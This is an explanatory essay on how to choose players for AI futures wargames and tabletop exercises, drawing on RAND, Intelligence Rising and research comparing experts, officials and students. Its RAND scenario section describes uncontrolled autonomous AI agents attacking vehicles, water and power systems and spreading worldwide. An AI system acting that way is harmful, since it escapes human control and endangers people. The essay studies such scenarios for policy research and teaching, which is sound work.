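# Choosing and Casting the Players in AI Futures Exercises

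## What AI futures exercises are and what their players are for

An AI futures exercise is a game, tabletop exercise or simulation in which people act out possible developments in artificial intelligence (AI) by making decisions for governments, companies or the AI systems themselves. Such exercises descend from the military wargame, which was developed in Prussia in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy and later spread to diplomacy, business, medicine and the classroom. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out an AI version in July 2017. RAND, an American policy research organisation, now runs a series for current and former officials. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of scenarios with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the event.

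Nobody can check an AI futures exercise against the events it depicts, because those events have not happened. Its results depend heavily on what the players know, want and believe, so choosing the players is a large part of the method.

### How a run works

A run is one complete playing of an exercise. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study of how wargames go wrong, divides the people present into players, controllers and observers. Players make the decisions, controllers run the exercise under a facilitator, and observers watch and take notes. Each player acts for a role, such as a president, a company's chief executive or an AI, and gets a role brief, which is written or spoken instructions on what that role wants and can do. The cast is the players in one run and their roles.

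The staff first present a scenario, the situation in which play begins. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe their own game, which lasts four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. In each turn, the players negotiate and choose private and public actions, and the facilitator then announces how the world has changed. Facilitators decide the result of each action, a step called adjudication, by judgement, rules, dice or a mixture of these.

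Suppose an exercise has reached 2029. One player is the US president, another the Chinese president, and a third the chief executive of Corvane, a fictional American AI company. During the ten minutes for talks, the US president presses Corvane to let government inspectors test its next model, and the chief executive agrees in return for cheap federal electricity. The players then submit their private actions. The chief executive moves half the company's safety testers to work on an AI system that designs its own successors, and the Chinese president orders spies to copy Corvane's latest model. Because Corvane has spent nothing on security for two turns, the facilitator puts the chance of a successful theft at one in three. She rolls a die, with a five or six meaning success, and gets a five. She tells the Chinese president in private, then announces to the room that Corvane has passed its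 government tests and its share price has doubled. The US president starts the next turn unaware of the theft or the safety testers' move.

The players and facilitator made up almost everything in that turn. A player who had run an AI lab might have expected the inspectors to notice the missing testers. A facilitator who had worked in counter-intelligence for a career might have put the chance of theft at 90%.

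After the last turn, the facilitator holds a debrief and reveals whatever stayed hidden. The players assess how well their roles met their goals and note any rulings they thought wrong. Avin and his co-authors consider this step crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Exercises differ in how much their designers fix beforehand. In free-form role-play, players pick their roles and attempt anything they like, and the facilitator decides the results based on their own picture of the world. Structured games fix the roles and add rules. Intelligence Rising, which grew out of free-form role-play, has four teams (two states and two technology companies), a limit of two policy actions per turn, and a chart showing which AI advances make others possible. In a committee-style crisis simulation, everyone sits on the same body, usually chaired by the facilitator, and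 faces the same emergency. Large games put dozens of people in one hall, mostly in teams, and no single facilitator can hear everything they say to each other. Structured games can also be large. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports conference sessions of Intelligence Rising with 20 to 60 players.

### Saying what the exercise is for

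In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND specialist in game design, advised officials who commission wargames to ask first whether the problem suits a game at all, then fix the purpose, and let the design follow. Organisers often start from a guest list instead. Games suit problems that depend on human decisions in conflict, and they help most early on, while the nature of the problem is still unclear. Bartels wrote that a wargame is not the best approach when the answer wanted is a number. AI policy suits games because outcomes depend on how several governments and companies react to one another, and nobody has a full list of the options open to them.

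Bartels's later review, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and his co-authors, distinguished four kinds of game that can inform policy: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, divides games more coarsely into teaching, exploration and analysis. Bartels's division is more useful for choosing players, with the addition of three purposes that concern the players' own minds.

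| Purpose | What the players contribute | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration: draw out how experts think a problem works and may develop | Knowledge | Specialists in each part of the problem |
| Alternative conditions: vary the circumstances and compare the decisions | Typical behaviour | People like the real decision-makers, with similar casts in every run |
| Innovation: find options outside the status quo | New ideas | A mixed group, including someone who can spot an unworkable idea |
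| Evaluation: judge decisions against a standard | Their performance | The people whose performance is in question, and a competent judge |
| Teaching: give players knowledge or skill | Effort and attention | The learners |
| Rehearsal: practise a response before anyone needs it | Authority to act on the lesson | Those who would do the job, or their deputies |
| Persuasion: change what players believe | Influence once they have left the room | Those whose opinion the organiser wants to move |

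In Bartels's four kinds, the players supply information to people outside the room. When the purpose is teaching, rehearsal or persuasion, the players are the audience, and even a good report on the session is worth little if the wrong people attended. Bartels wrote in War on the Rocks that the people who learn most from a wargame are those who play it, particularly in a role other than their own job. Rich Girven of RAND argues for rehearsal, calling preparedness a discipline that people must practise before the future arrives.

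Persuasion has its own row because it is easily labeled as teaching. Intelligence Rising has two stated purposes, to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Raising awareness is a respectable aim, but it calls for players who are not yet convinced of the risks, whereas exploring futures calls for players who know the subject.

Purposes can also conflict when choosing a single player. A deputy secretary who has been through a crisis scenario once is better prepared for a real crisis, but she is a worse subject for the next comparison between experimental conditions because she knows what happens in turn two.

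### From the purpose to the cast

Five steps lead from a purpose to a list of names, and the order matters.

1. Write, in one sentence, the claim you want to be able to make afterwards.
2. Name the people that sentence is about. They may be cabinet members, lab executives or the players themselves.
3. List the roles the question needs, and drop any that could sit silent without changing the answer.
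4. Beside each role, write what its player must know. Mark what a role brief can supply, such as a budget or a legal power, and what only experience can.
5. Only now set the number of players, by multiplying roles by seats per role.

Intelligence Rising sessions outside conferences usually have eight to twelve players, in four teams of two or three. Beyond that size, an organiser generally learns more from another run than from another player. Players in one run react to each other, so even twelve capable players produce only one story about how a crisis went. RAND kept its AI exercises to two hours with no preparation so that it could repeat them with different groups. By April 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) could draw on ten runs of one scenario with 119 participants.

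### Two questions worked through

In 2025, RAND asked four groups how a US national security committee would respond to an attack by uncontrolled AI agents, meaning AI programs that act on their own and that nobody can call off. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. The players formed a mock Principals Committee, where the heads of departments and agencies agree on advice for the president. In turn one, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In turn two, a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents launched the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

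RAND's team wanted to know which issues players struggled to make sense of, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which response plans they found missing. Claims about these things are more about the problem than about the office-holders, so a wider range of people can provide evidence for them. The more ambitious claim that "the committee would do X" is about a handful of named office-holders, and supporting it would take those people, or others very like them, over many runs. In Bartels's terms, RAND's exercise moved from studying typical behaviour towards system exploration.

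RAND based the roles on the committee's membership. It invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, because the scenario involved all of them. Every group doubted whether the government could order a wide shutdown of the affected machines, and noted that it would need the companies that build and run them. A group in which nobody knows the government's legal powers or the companies will raise that question without answering it. Its discussion can support the claim that officials will need an answer, but not a claim about what the answer is. RAND also mixed technical and non-technical policymakers, because a real committee would contain both. It set a minimum of ten players and a maximum of 16.

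In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait; if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw little chance of doing both. The same concern arose in four differently composed groups, which is decent evidence that attribution would matter. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the script hid the culprit throughout turn one and so made attribution the obvious subject. The runs don't show which option a real committee would choose, and one of the four had no current or former principal among its players.

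The second question, what students learn about AI races, reverses nearly every choice. The claim might be that "after one afternoon, students on this course can explain why two companies that both want safe AI may still push each other to hurry." Because the claim is about students, the players should be students. Former officials would add realism, but whatever a table then said about racing might be their view and not the students'. The eight roles that Avin and colleagues devised would work: the presidents of China and the United States with their defence chiefs, and the chief executives of Tencent and Alphabet with their heads of AI research. They noticed that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but knew much less about technology executives or heads of labs. The company roles therefore need longer briefs, and perhaps reading the week before.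 A class of 24 makes three tables of eight, which gives three runs and requires three facilitators.

The claim also determines what to measure. The teacher has to ask students the same question before and after play, and ideally ask a similar class that had a lecture instead. The teacher's impressions are not enough to support the claim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought a session could change players' beliefs a great deal, but they labeled this as facilitators' impressions, with a study using surveys and interviews still to come.

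Students can also learn something false. If the rules reward the company that moves first, a class will conclude that moving first is an advantage, even though the rules produced that result.

### A teaching game read as a forecast

It is easy to run one of these exercises for the players' benefit and then mistakenly read the transcript as evidence about the world. Intelligence Rising's makers, for example, describe it as designed mainly for teaching, yet their paper offers policymakers the storylines that recurred over 43 games as foresight. In those games, companies generally fell into a race, blocs formed along national lines, and the losing side often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI.

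Much of this was built into the game before play began. The game deals specifically with race-like conditions among states and technology companies. Its designers set AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking it might come sooner than they had expected. That choice suits teaching or persuasion but distorts a forecast. The facilitators who ruled on the players' actions had also helped design the game and later wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

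In their defence, players could attempt any policy they liked, so the rules did not dictate the plot, and the speeded-up progress turned out closer to events than their own earlier expectations. Role-play also has some record as a forecasting method. Avin and his co-authors cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts badly when they were only asked to imagine themselves in the other side's place, and that groups who acted out the parties did much better. But those predictions concerned single conflicts, and the researchers could check them against real outcomes. There is no such check on a game that invents a decade of technology, elections and wars, and errors in its early turns carry into the later ones.

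The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show why and how an outcome came about, which is about right. On that view, the 43 games yield a useful hypothesis that a state which expects to lose an AI race and has no guarantee of its own survival may come to see attack as self-defence. To estimate how likely that is, someone would have to go back to the first step and write a claim about Chinese and American leaders. At the second step, they would find that the existing players, who had come together largely by word of mouth among people already interested in AI risk, were the wrong ones.

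## Students, researchers, lab staff or officials: what expertise changes

Choosing players to suit a purpose makes sense only if different people would play differently. Research only partly supports most organisers' assumptions that players differ in this way and that a more expert cast gives a better result. Much depends on what the experts are expert in.

In the exercise with Corvane, the fictional AI company, a player with expertise in AI knows roughly how many testers a lab needs to check a new model, and would see the danger in moving half of them to other work. A player who has worked in the White House knows whether a president can send inspectors into a private company without going to Congress. A player who has made decisions in a crisis has had to act on contradictory reports under a deadline, and knows how often the first report is wrong. One person rarely has all three kinds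 of knowledge. A safety researcher may know a great deal about models and nothing about executive orders, and a retired general may have managed several crises without learning how a lab decides to release a model.

### Predicting what the parties to a conflict will do

Avin and his co-authors argued that role-play can forecast, relying on experiments by Kesten Green, then at Monash University, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. Green and Armstrong disguised the parties in real conflicts, then gave people a short description of the conflict and a list of decisions the parties might have made. Each person picked one, and the experimenters compared it with what had happened. The conflicts included a border dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s and a dispute between football players and their management.

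Green and Armstrong, in *The Ombudsman* (2007), compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight such conflicts. Both groups used their unaided judgement, reading the description and thinking about it. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reported in *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* that the experts were right 32% of the time and the undergraduate novices 29%, while guessing would have scored 28%. Experts with long experience did no better than those with less, yet they were confident in their forecasts.

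In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether people could forecast decisions in nine conflicts by first thinking through how each party would view the situation. The 27 experts, who were naval postgraduate students, were right 31% of the time, and the 103 novices, who were second-year university students, were right 33% of the time. When groups of novices instead acted out the same conflicts, each person taking one party's role and negotiating with the others, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

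| Method | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement (eight conflicts) | 29% | 32% |
| Thinking through each party's view (nine conflicts) | 33% | 31% |
| Acting out the conflict (nine conflicts) | 60% | No result |

The gap between novices who acted out the conflict and experts using unaided judgement is larger than it looks from the raw percentages, because guessing alone scores 28%. The novices gained 32 of the 72 points between guessing and perfect accuracy (44%), while the experts gained four (about 6%).

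In an earlier experiment, published in 2002, Green gave six conflicts to 21 game theorists, who study mathematically how rational parties behave in conflicts. Their predictions were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people using unaided judgement and 64% for people who acted the conflicts out.

Avin and colleagues think acting helps so much because it is hard to work out alone how several parties with different goals will react to one another. A forecaster working alone has to imagine that the management refuses, that the players then threaten to strike, and that the management then gives way or doesn't. In a role-play, someone actually refuses, and the person opposite has to respond. Roles also affect people's judgment. Avin and colleagues mention a study by Cyert, March and Starbuck, whose subjects made very different forecasts from the same data depending on the role they had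 to play. That sort of bias is a problem for an analyst but useful in a simulation of people who have it too.

The experiments drew criticism, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several commentaries beside Green's 2002 paper, along with his reply. He later enlarged the set of conflicts, but nine is still very few. His 2002 figure for role-play comes from 158 forecasts, but these were repeated attempts at the same six conflicts, so a method that happened to suit four of them would look good overall. The experimenters also chose the conflicts. If they tended to pick ones that were memorable for their surprising outcomes, ordinary judgement would do badly on them whoever was judging. Participants also chose from a short list of options, whereas players in an AI futures exercise usually have to come up with their own.

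For casting, though, the most important limit is that only novices acted out the conflicts, which leaves one cell of the table empty. The experiments therefore don't show whether a group of experts acting them out would have scored 60%, 80% or 45%. The results show that experts are no better than novices at forecasting from a desk, though people often cite them as showing that experts are no better in general.

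The results also apply better to some roles in AI exercises than to others. A pay dispute or a quarrel over a border involves motives that any adult understands, and a page of description can supply the rest. The same may be true of playing a US president in an AI exercise, but it is hardly true of playing the head of an AI lab, a role that Avin's players knew much less about. A novice who doesn't know what a lab head worries about will probably borrow ideas from films or the news, and interaction won't correct those ideas if everyone else at the table shares them.

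### Officials compared with students and the public

Political scientists have a larger body of evidence, because they have long worried about whether experiments on students can explain how presidents make decisions. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) tested this in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?* They gave the same counterterrorism problem to a group of military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than one in ten officers.

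Most students wanted to act too, but the officers leaned much more strongly that way. In an exercise, a difference of that size can change the story. A committee of ten will have a real debate about waiting if one player in three argues for it, but probably not if only one in ten does.

Joshua Kertzer of Harvard collected 26 such comparisons, including the one by Mintz and his co-authors, for *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). In each study, researchers had run the same randomised experiment on elites (current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people) and on either the public or a convenience sample such as students. Kertzer asked whether the treatment changed the two groups' answers by different amounts.

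In an invented example, researchers tell half of a group of officials and half of a group from the public that an AI company has hidden an accident, then ask everyone whether the government should shut down the company's model. Hearing about the accident raises support for a shutdown from 40% to 55% among the public and from 60% to 72% among officials. The treatment effects are 15 and 12 points, and Kertzer's comparison concerns the three-point difference between them. It does not include the gap in overall support, even though officials support a shutdown much more than the public does.

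In 39 of Kertzer's 162 comparisons, or 24%, treatment effects differed significantly between elites and the public. But at the usual 5% threshold, about eight differences would be significant by chance even if the two groups responded identically. He therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and tightens the threshold for each according to its rank and the total number of tests. Nineteen differences, or 11.7% of the comparisons, remained significant. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently elites make decisions.

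In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalyzed the data and judged that 23 of the 162 treatments didn't belong because they were placebos, had nothing to do with politics, or only checked whether participants had understood the experiment. They then pooled similar treatments from the same study to make better use of small elite samples. The share of significant differences after the correction rose from 12% to 23%, but they concluded that Kertzer's main claim still held.

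Their other finding is a stronger reason to doubt that the two groups respond alike. Most of the treatments had no significant effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public samples, and only 30 the elites. When a treatment affects neither group, their responses will look alike, but that isn't evidence that they would respond alike to a treatment that had an effect. The two groups differed significantly in 12 of the 28 cases (43%) where the treatment affected the public, and in 19 of the 30 (63%) where it affected the elites.

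Those last percentages probably overstate the gap, because selecting cases where one group showed a large effect also selects cases where chance exaggerated that group's effect and widened its distance from the other's. Guntermann and Lenz call the numbers too small for strong conclusions. Restricting the comparison to elite samples of more than 50 people left the share at 26%, close to the overall 23%, so small samples of officials are not the whole explanation. Officials and ordinary people often seem to respond alike, but nobody yet knows how often they do so when the stimulus is strong, as an AI futures exercise is meant to be.

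We also can't tell from these figures whether the groups ever move in opposite directions. Guntermann and Lenz plotted the absolute value of each difference, so a gap of a given size looks the same whether officials moved further than students or moved the other way. The distinction matters to someone running a game. If officials respond more weakly than students to news of a cyberattack, a student run will exaggerate the effect but get its direction right, whereas if officials calm down where students escalate, it will get the direction wrong.

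The groups may also start with different opinions. Kertzer compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, using 12 rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018. Across the issues in each round, the correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and the public therefore came from demographic differences, and less of it from anything leaders learned in office. Among people who received no experimental treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation, 0.87, between the answers of elites and the public.

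A high correlation shows that two groups rank the options alike, but not that they favour each option equally. If officials favoured every option by 20 points more than the public did, the correlation would be perfect, but a student cast would still understate officials' support for each one by 20 points. Kertzer's results and the counterterrorism experiment can therefore both be right. An exercise that compares conditions, such as the same crisis with and without a hotline to Beijing, needs players who respond to the change as officials would. An exercise meant to show what a committee would decide needs players who also favour each option about as much as officials do, and there is much less evidence that substitutes do this.

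### What officials don't know

Officials are sometimes a poor guide even to matters close to their work. The player cast as president will at some point say what voters would accept, and the others will tend to believe it if that player once worked in the White House. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, tested such judgements using seven paired surveys, run between 2004 and 2024, of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. On 24 questions, the elites systematically thought the public more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much support from an international organisation would sway people. If a former official blocks an AI treaty on the grounds that the public would never accept it, the facilitator should treat that claim as a player's opinion when adjudicating.

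Holding office doesn't reliably make people more principled about power either. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas, Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found them all similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The most willing were committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts, and those who saw their opponents as especially threatening. In an exercise about whether leaders would use a powerful AI to stay in office, a player's beliefs about the other side may matter more than whether he has held office.

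None of this evidence tests what officials most obviously know, such as which agency can act, how long a legal opinion takes and who has to sign it. The survey experiments give everyone a short scenario and a question, so participants don't need that knowledge. Participants also answer alone, without the arguments of a real committee. The similarities found between officials and the public therefore come from conditions in which institutional expertise had little chance to affect the answers.

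### Wargames with different pools of players

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defends wargames as a research method because their setting resembles real decisions more closely than a survey does, and it treats recruitment as part of the research design. Students can be used to test a theory about how people in general behave under threat, but not one about how the National Security Council uses intelligence. Most questions about AI crises involve both general human behaviour and the workings of particular institutions, and an organiser can often separate the two.

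More than 500 people played the International Crisis Wargame, which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran from 2018. Small teams acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied at random whether a team had a cyber weapon that could reach the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness, so they could trace differences between teams to the cyber weapons. Even a game this large can't isolate the effect of expertise in the same way, because researchers can't randomly assign military experience. A team of officers will also be older than a team of students, more likely to be men, and more used to one another's company, and any of these could explain a difference in play.

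A more basic obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose officials would order a wide shutdown of infected machines in 90% of runs, and students in only 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 20 runs with each group. At ten players a run, that makes 400 players, 200 of them officials. RAND's ten runs of its viral scenario used 119 players of all kinds.

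Anyone who runs exercises regularly can use an easier test that adds almost no work. Before the discussion in turn one begins, each player writes down what he or she would do, without conferring. These answers are independent, so about 20 people from each group, or two tables of each, would be enough to reveal a difference of the same size. The answers measure only what people bring into the room. Green's results give good reason to think that what happens afterwards matters a great deal, so the written answers can supplement the runs but not replace them. Comparing the answers with the group's eventual decision also shows how far the discussion moved people.

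### The evidence from AI exercises

Evidence from exercises about AI is much weaker. RAND mixed technical and non-technical policymakers within its groups, so its runs can't isolate what either kind contributes. A later section covers comparisons between human players and language models.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players on government teams in Intelligence Rising often struggled to devise inventive or effective regulation, a pattern that recurred across 43 games. This observation could easily be mistaken for a result. They see it as a reason for outside experts to advise governments early. For example, government teams responded to problems created by products already on the market and neglected future problems. Some players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on the most powerful AI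 in the game.

The remark is weak evidence that governments lack ideas, and weaker evidence about what kind of player would have had them, though it will sound plausible to anyone who has watched a regulator try to keep up with a new technology.

The remark rests on the memories of the game's three lead facilitators, who each listed what they recalled and then grouped their lists together in a joint session. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also been swapping impressions for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be.

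The players were also mostly not officials. Outside conferences, the game was run for seven think tanks or non-profit organisations, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurers and three groups of other kinds. There is no separate category for government. The facilitators were therefore mainly observing outsiders imagining how government works.

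The game's design might make even professional regulators look uninventive. Its makers say they built it so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The government team therefore starts behind and gets two policy actions a turn, and a facilitator who expects governments to lag decides whether its policies work. For their main activity, research, companies choose projects from a ready-made chart of technologies, while the government team has to come up with its own policies.

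Finally, nobody compared these players with experienced officials in the same seats under the same rules, so we can't conclude that inexperience caused the poor policies. The players may instead have lacked ready-made options, which a role brief can fix. A change to the game in 2023 came close to testing this explanation. The designers added a "policy tree", a structured set of policies drawn from recent research on governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of their analysis. If government teams did much better with the policy tree, the problem was a lack of options. If they still struggled, the case for recruiting people who have made policy would be stronger.

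The facilitators' other remarks about backgrounds need the same caution, though some are useful. Players with technical training in AI tended to concentrate on capabilities and research breakthroughs, and players from policy or business on governance and markets. As players' knowledge of AI risk grew over the four years, the games spent more time on the harder problems of racing and coordination. This fits what Avin and colleagues saw in their earlier games, which were more useful for everyone when players arrived with some knowledge of AI and of the settings where people make decisions about it. Expertise in AI seems to affect what players discuss and how quickly they get to it.

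Whether expertise affects players' final decisions is less clear. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and many knew the safety arguments well. Yet no team that reached the most powerful AI chose to delay its release because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. The obvious explanation is that the role's incentives and the rules for winning outweighed what the players knew.

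Players' confidence is weak evidence that they are playing a role accurately. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable acting for Western governments and companies than for Chinese ones, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that greater comfort meant greater accuracy. A fluent player sounds like an expert, and the other players know too little to object.

### Matching the groups to the purposes

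An organiser with few experts doesn't have to cast them all as players. A lawyer who knows the US government's emergency powers can sit to the side and answer questions from any table, which lets her correct the same error in three runs at once. If she plays the attorney general, she can correct it only in her own run, and she may become the most influential person there for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. Experience of crises is harder to share this way because it shows in how a person handles the discussion, so people who have it need to be at the table as players.

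The table below uses the purposes set out in the previous section. Some evidence supports the entries on company roles and on officials' grasp of public opinion. Most of the others are judgements about what people in each group are likely to know, and an individual player may be an exception to any of them.

| Group | What they bring | What they usually lack | Purposes they suit |
|---|---|---|---|
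| Students | Time, numbers enough for many runs, and little reputation to protect | Knowledge of how governments and labs work, and experience of crisis decisions | Teaching; trying out a new design; a first comparison of conditions, where the question is about people in general |
| AI safety and governance researchers | Understanding of AI systems and their risks, and familiarity with policies already proposed | Knowledge of legal powers, budgets and office politics, and practice at deciding under pressure | System exploration, especially of how the technology may develop; innovation, with an official present to spot unworkable ideas |
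| AI lab staff | Knowledge of how companies train, test and release models, and of the commercial pressures on them | Knowledge of how governments decide, and often the freedom to speak openly about their employer | System exploration where company decisions matter; rehearsal of a company's own response |
| Current and former officials | Knowledge of who can order what, and in some cases experience of real crises | Technical knowledge of AI, time, and often an accurate picture of public opinion | Rehearsal; evaluation; persuasion, where officials are the audience; comparison of conditions, where the claim is about officials |

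## When the players share a view of AI

A cast can include students, researchers, lab staff and officials and still agree on nearly everything that matters to the scenario. If they all heard about the exercise from the same circle of friends, they may all expect AI to outdo human researchers within a few years and fear what follows. Such beliefs make up a shared worldview if most players held them before the exercise. Ten officials who all regard AI as just another software industry also share a worldview, and it will affect their run just as much.

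### How a shared belief affects each step of a run

Suppose every player in the Corvane exercise expects that AI systems able to design their own successors will exist by 2029. The chief executive has moved half the company's safety testers to building such a system. At the start of the next turn, the facilitator announces that the system has produced a model twice as capable as the last. She rolled a die to decide whether the Chinese theft succeeded, but she didn't roll for the new system because no one at the table, including her, thought it might fail. A player who had watched AI projects disappoint for ten years would probably have asked for a roll. If the roll had gone badly, the rest of the exercise would have been about a company that gave up half its safety testing for nothing.

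The players share a view of AI because of who gets invited. Organisers invite people they know and people who have shown interest, and someone who gives up an afternoon to act out an AI catastrophe usually thinks one is possible. Some organisers make this a condition. *AGI development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a game based on Intelligence Rising and asks that players and facilitators have a basic understanding of AI development and of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Someone who thinks those risks are imaginary would struggle to meet the condition. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most serious problems.

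Beliefs also determine which roles exist. The same post includes the "AI Alignment Community" (researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as an actor with its own goals and resources, alongside the American and Chinese governments, Tencent and Alphabet. A group of trade officials might have given that seat to a chipmaker. Intelligence Rising's designers tried other teams in their early free-form games and found that actors who neither did AI research nor had direct power to govern it had few options and seldom changed the outcome. Such actors may have little influence in the real world too, but the facilitators decided what their moves achieved, so the result partly reflects the facilitators' own view of who matters.

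Players propose the actions they think would work. If they all believe that a lead in AI will settle who runs the world, an attack on a rival's data centre sounds reasonable by the fourth turn. If half of them doubt it, someone will ask why a president would risk a war over a software product, and the attacker will have to answer.

Even when players object, the organisers may treat the objection as a mistake. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to take control of the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues allow that their doubts may have reflected a realistic view of markets, but discuss them under common misconceptions and suggest that the players may have had trouble imagining extreme cases.

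The facilitator then has to rule. When an American government team in Intelligence Rising tried to nationalise an AI company, the facilitators demanded extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. They later reported, as one of the patterns they had seen, that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, often to China's advantage. They are probably right about Congress and the courts, but their rulings would have produced some such pattern even if American teams had tried to nationalise companies as often as Chinese teams did.

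### Who played Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the fullest public record of its players. The record covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, so the beliefs in it predate the AI systems of the past two years. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members.

| Setting | Games |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
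| Think tanks and non-profit organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other groups | 3 |
| Total | 43 |

Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were entirely online. None took place in China, although the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company are two of the game's four teams.

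The preprint reports that clients paid for 22 of the 38 arranged games and got 17 free, which adds up to 39. The 2025 journal version repeats these figures. The list of games at the end of that version marks 22 as paid, but one of these was a conference session in the United States in March 2023. Outside the conferences, then, clients paid for 21 games and got 17 free.

In at least ten of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields. In 14 more, at least a couple of players worked in those fields or were training to join them. At least 39 games therefore had some expert players, and in at least 25, or 58%, most players worked in those fields or were training to join them.

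Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this expertise in favour of the game's realism, and it surely helped. But many people who work on AI governance chose the field because the technology worried them, so they are not a random sample of people who understand AI. The expertise figures are therefore also a rough guide to what the players believed about AI, and the only one in the record, since the facilitators did not log players' views before the game.

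Most of the players came through word of mouth, and players tended to be young, well educated and well off. Existing facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks. The three who ran all 43 games describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. So the facilitator who judged whether a move was plausible had often come through much the same acquaintances as the player who proposed it. The three would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare results.

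Their account of China shows why that would help. The players tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the games that China won were often those in which safety work had gone furthest. The facilitators write that over the years they have grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. There are respectable arguments for that position, but the games can't add much to them, because the facilitators were watching people worried about AI safety imagine how Chinese leaders would behave.

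### Why no team waited

The most advanced technology in Intelligence Rising is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that develops it may deploy it, and a dice roll then determines whether it is safe. No team ever accepted the facilitator's offer to wait for safety reasons, although many players came from safety-aware backgrounds and had spent earlier turns urging others to take safety seriously.

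The rules can explain this behavior without assuming that safety-minded people abandon their principles once power is within reach. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the authors call the game implicitly zero-sum. Often more than one team reaches the technology on the final turn, when it is too late to benefit from waiting. Each team then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems turns out unsafe.

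A hypothetical example shows how little a team gains by waiting. Two teams hold the technology, and each system independently has an 80% chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If one team waits, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 80%, but the rival wins alone. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 to the team, a safe shared victory is worth 1, and a safe victory for the rival is worth *v*. Deploying is then worth 0.64 and waiting is worth 0.8*v*, so the team should wait only if *v* is above 0.8. It would have to value the rival's victory more than 80% as much as a shared one, even though the aim of the game is to win.

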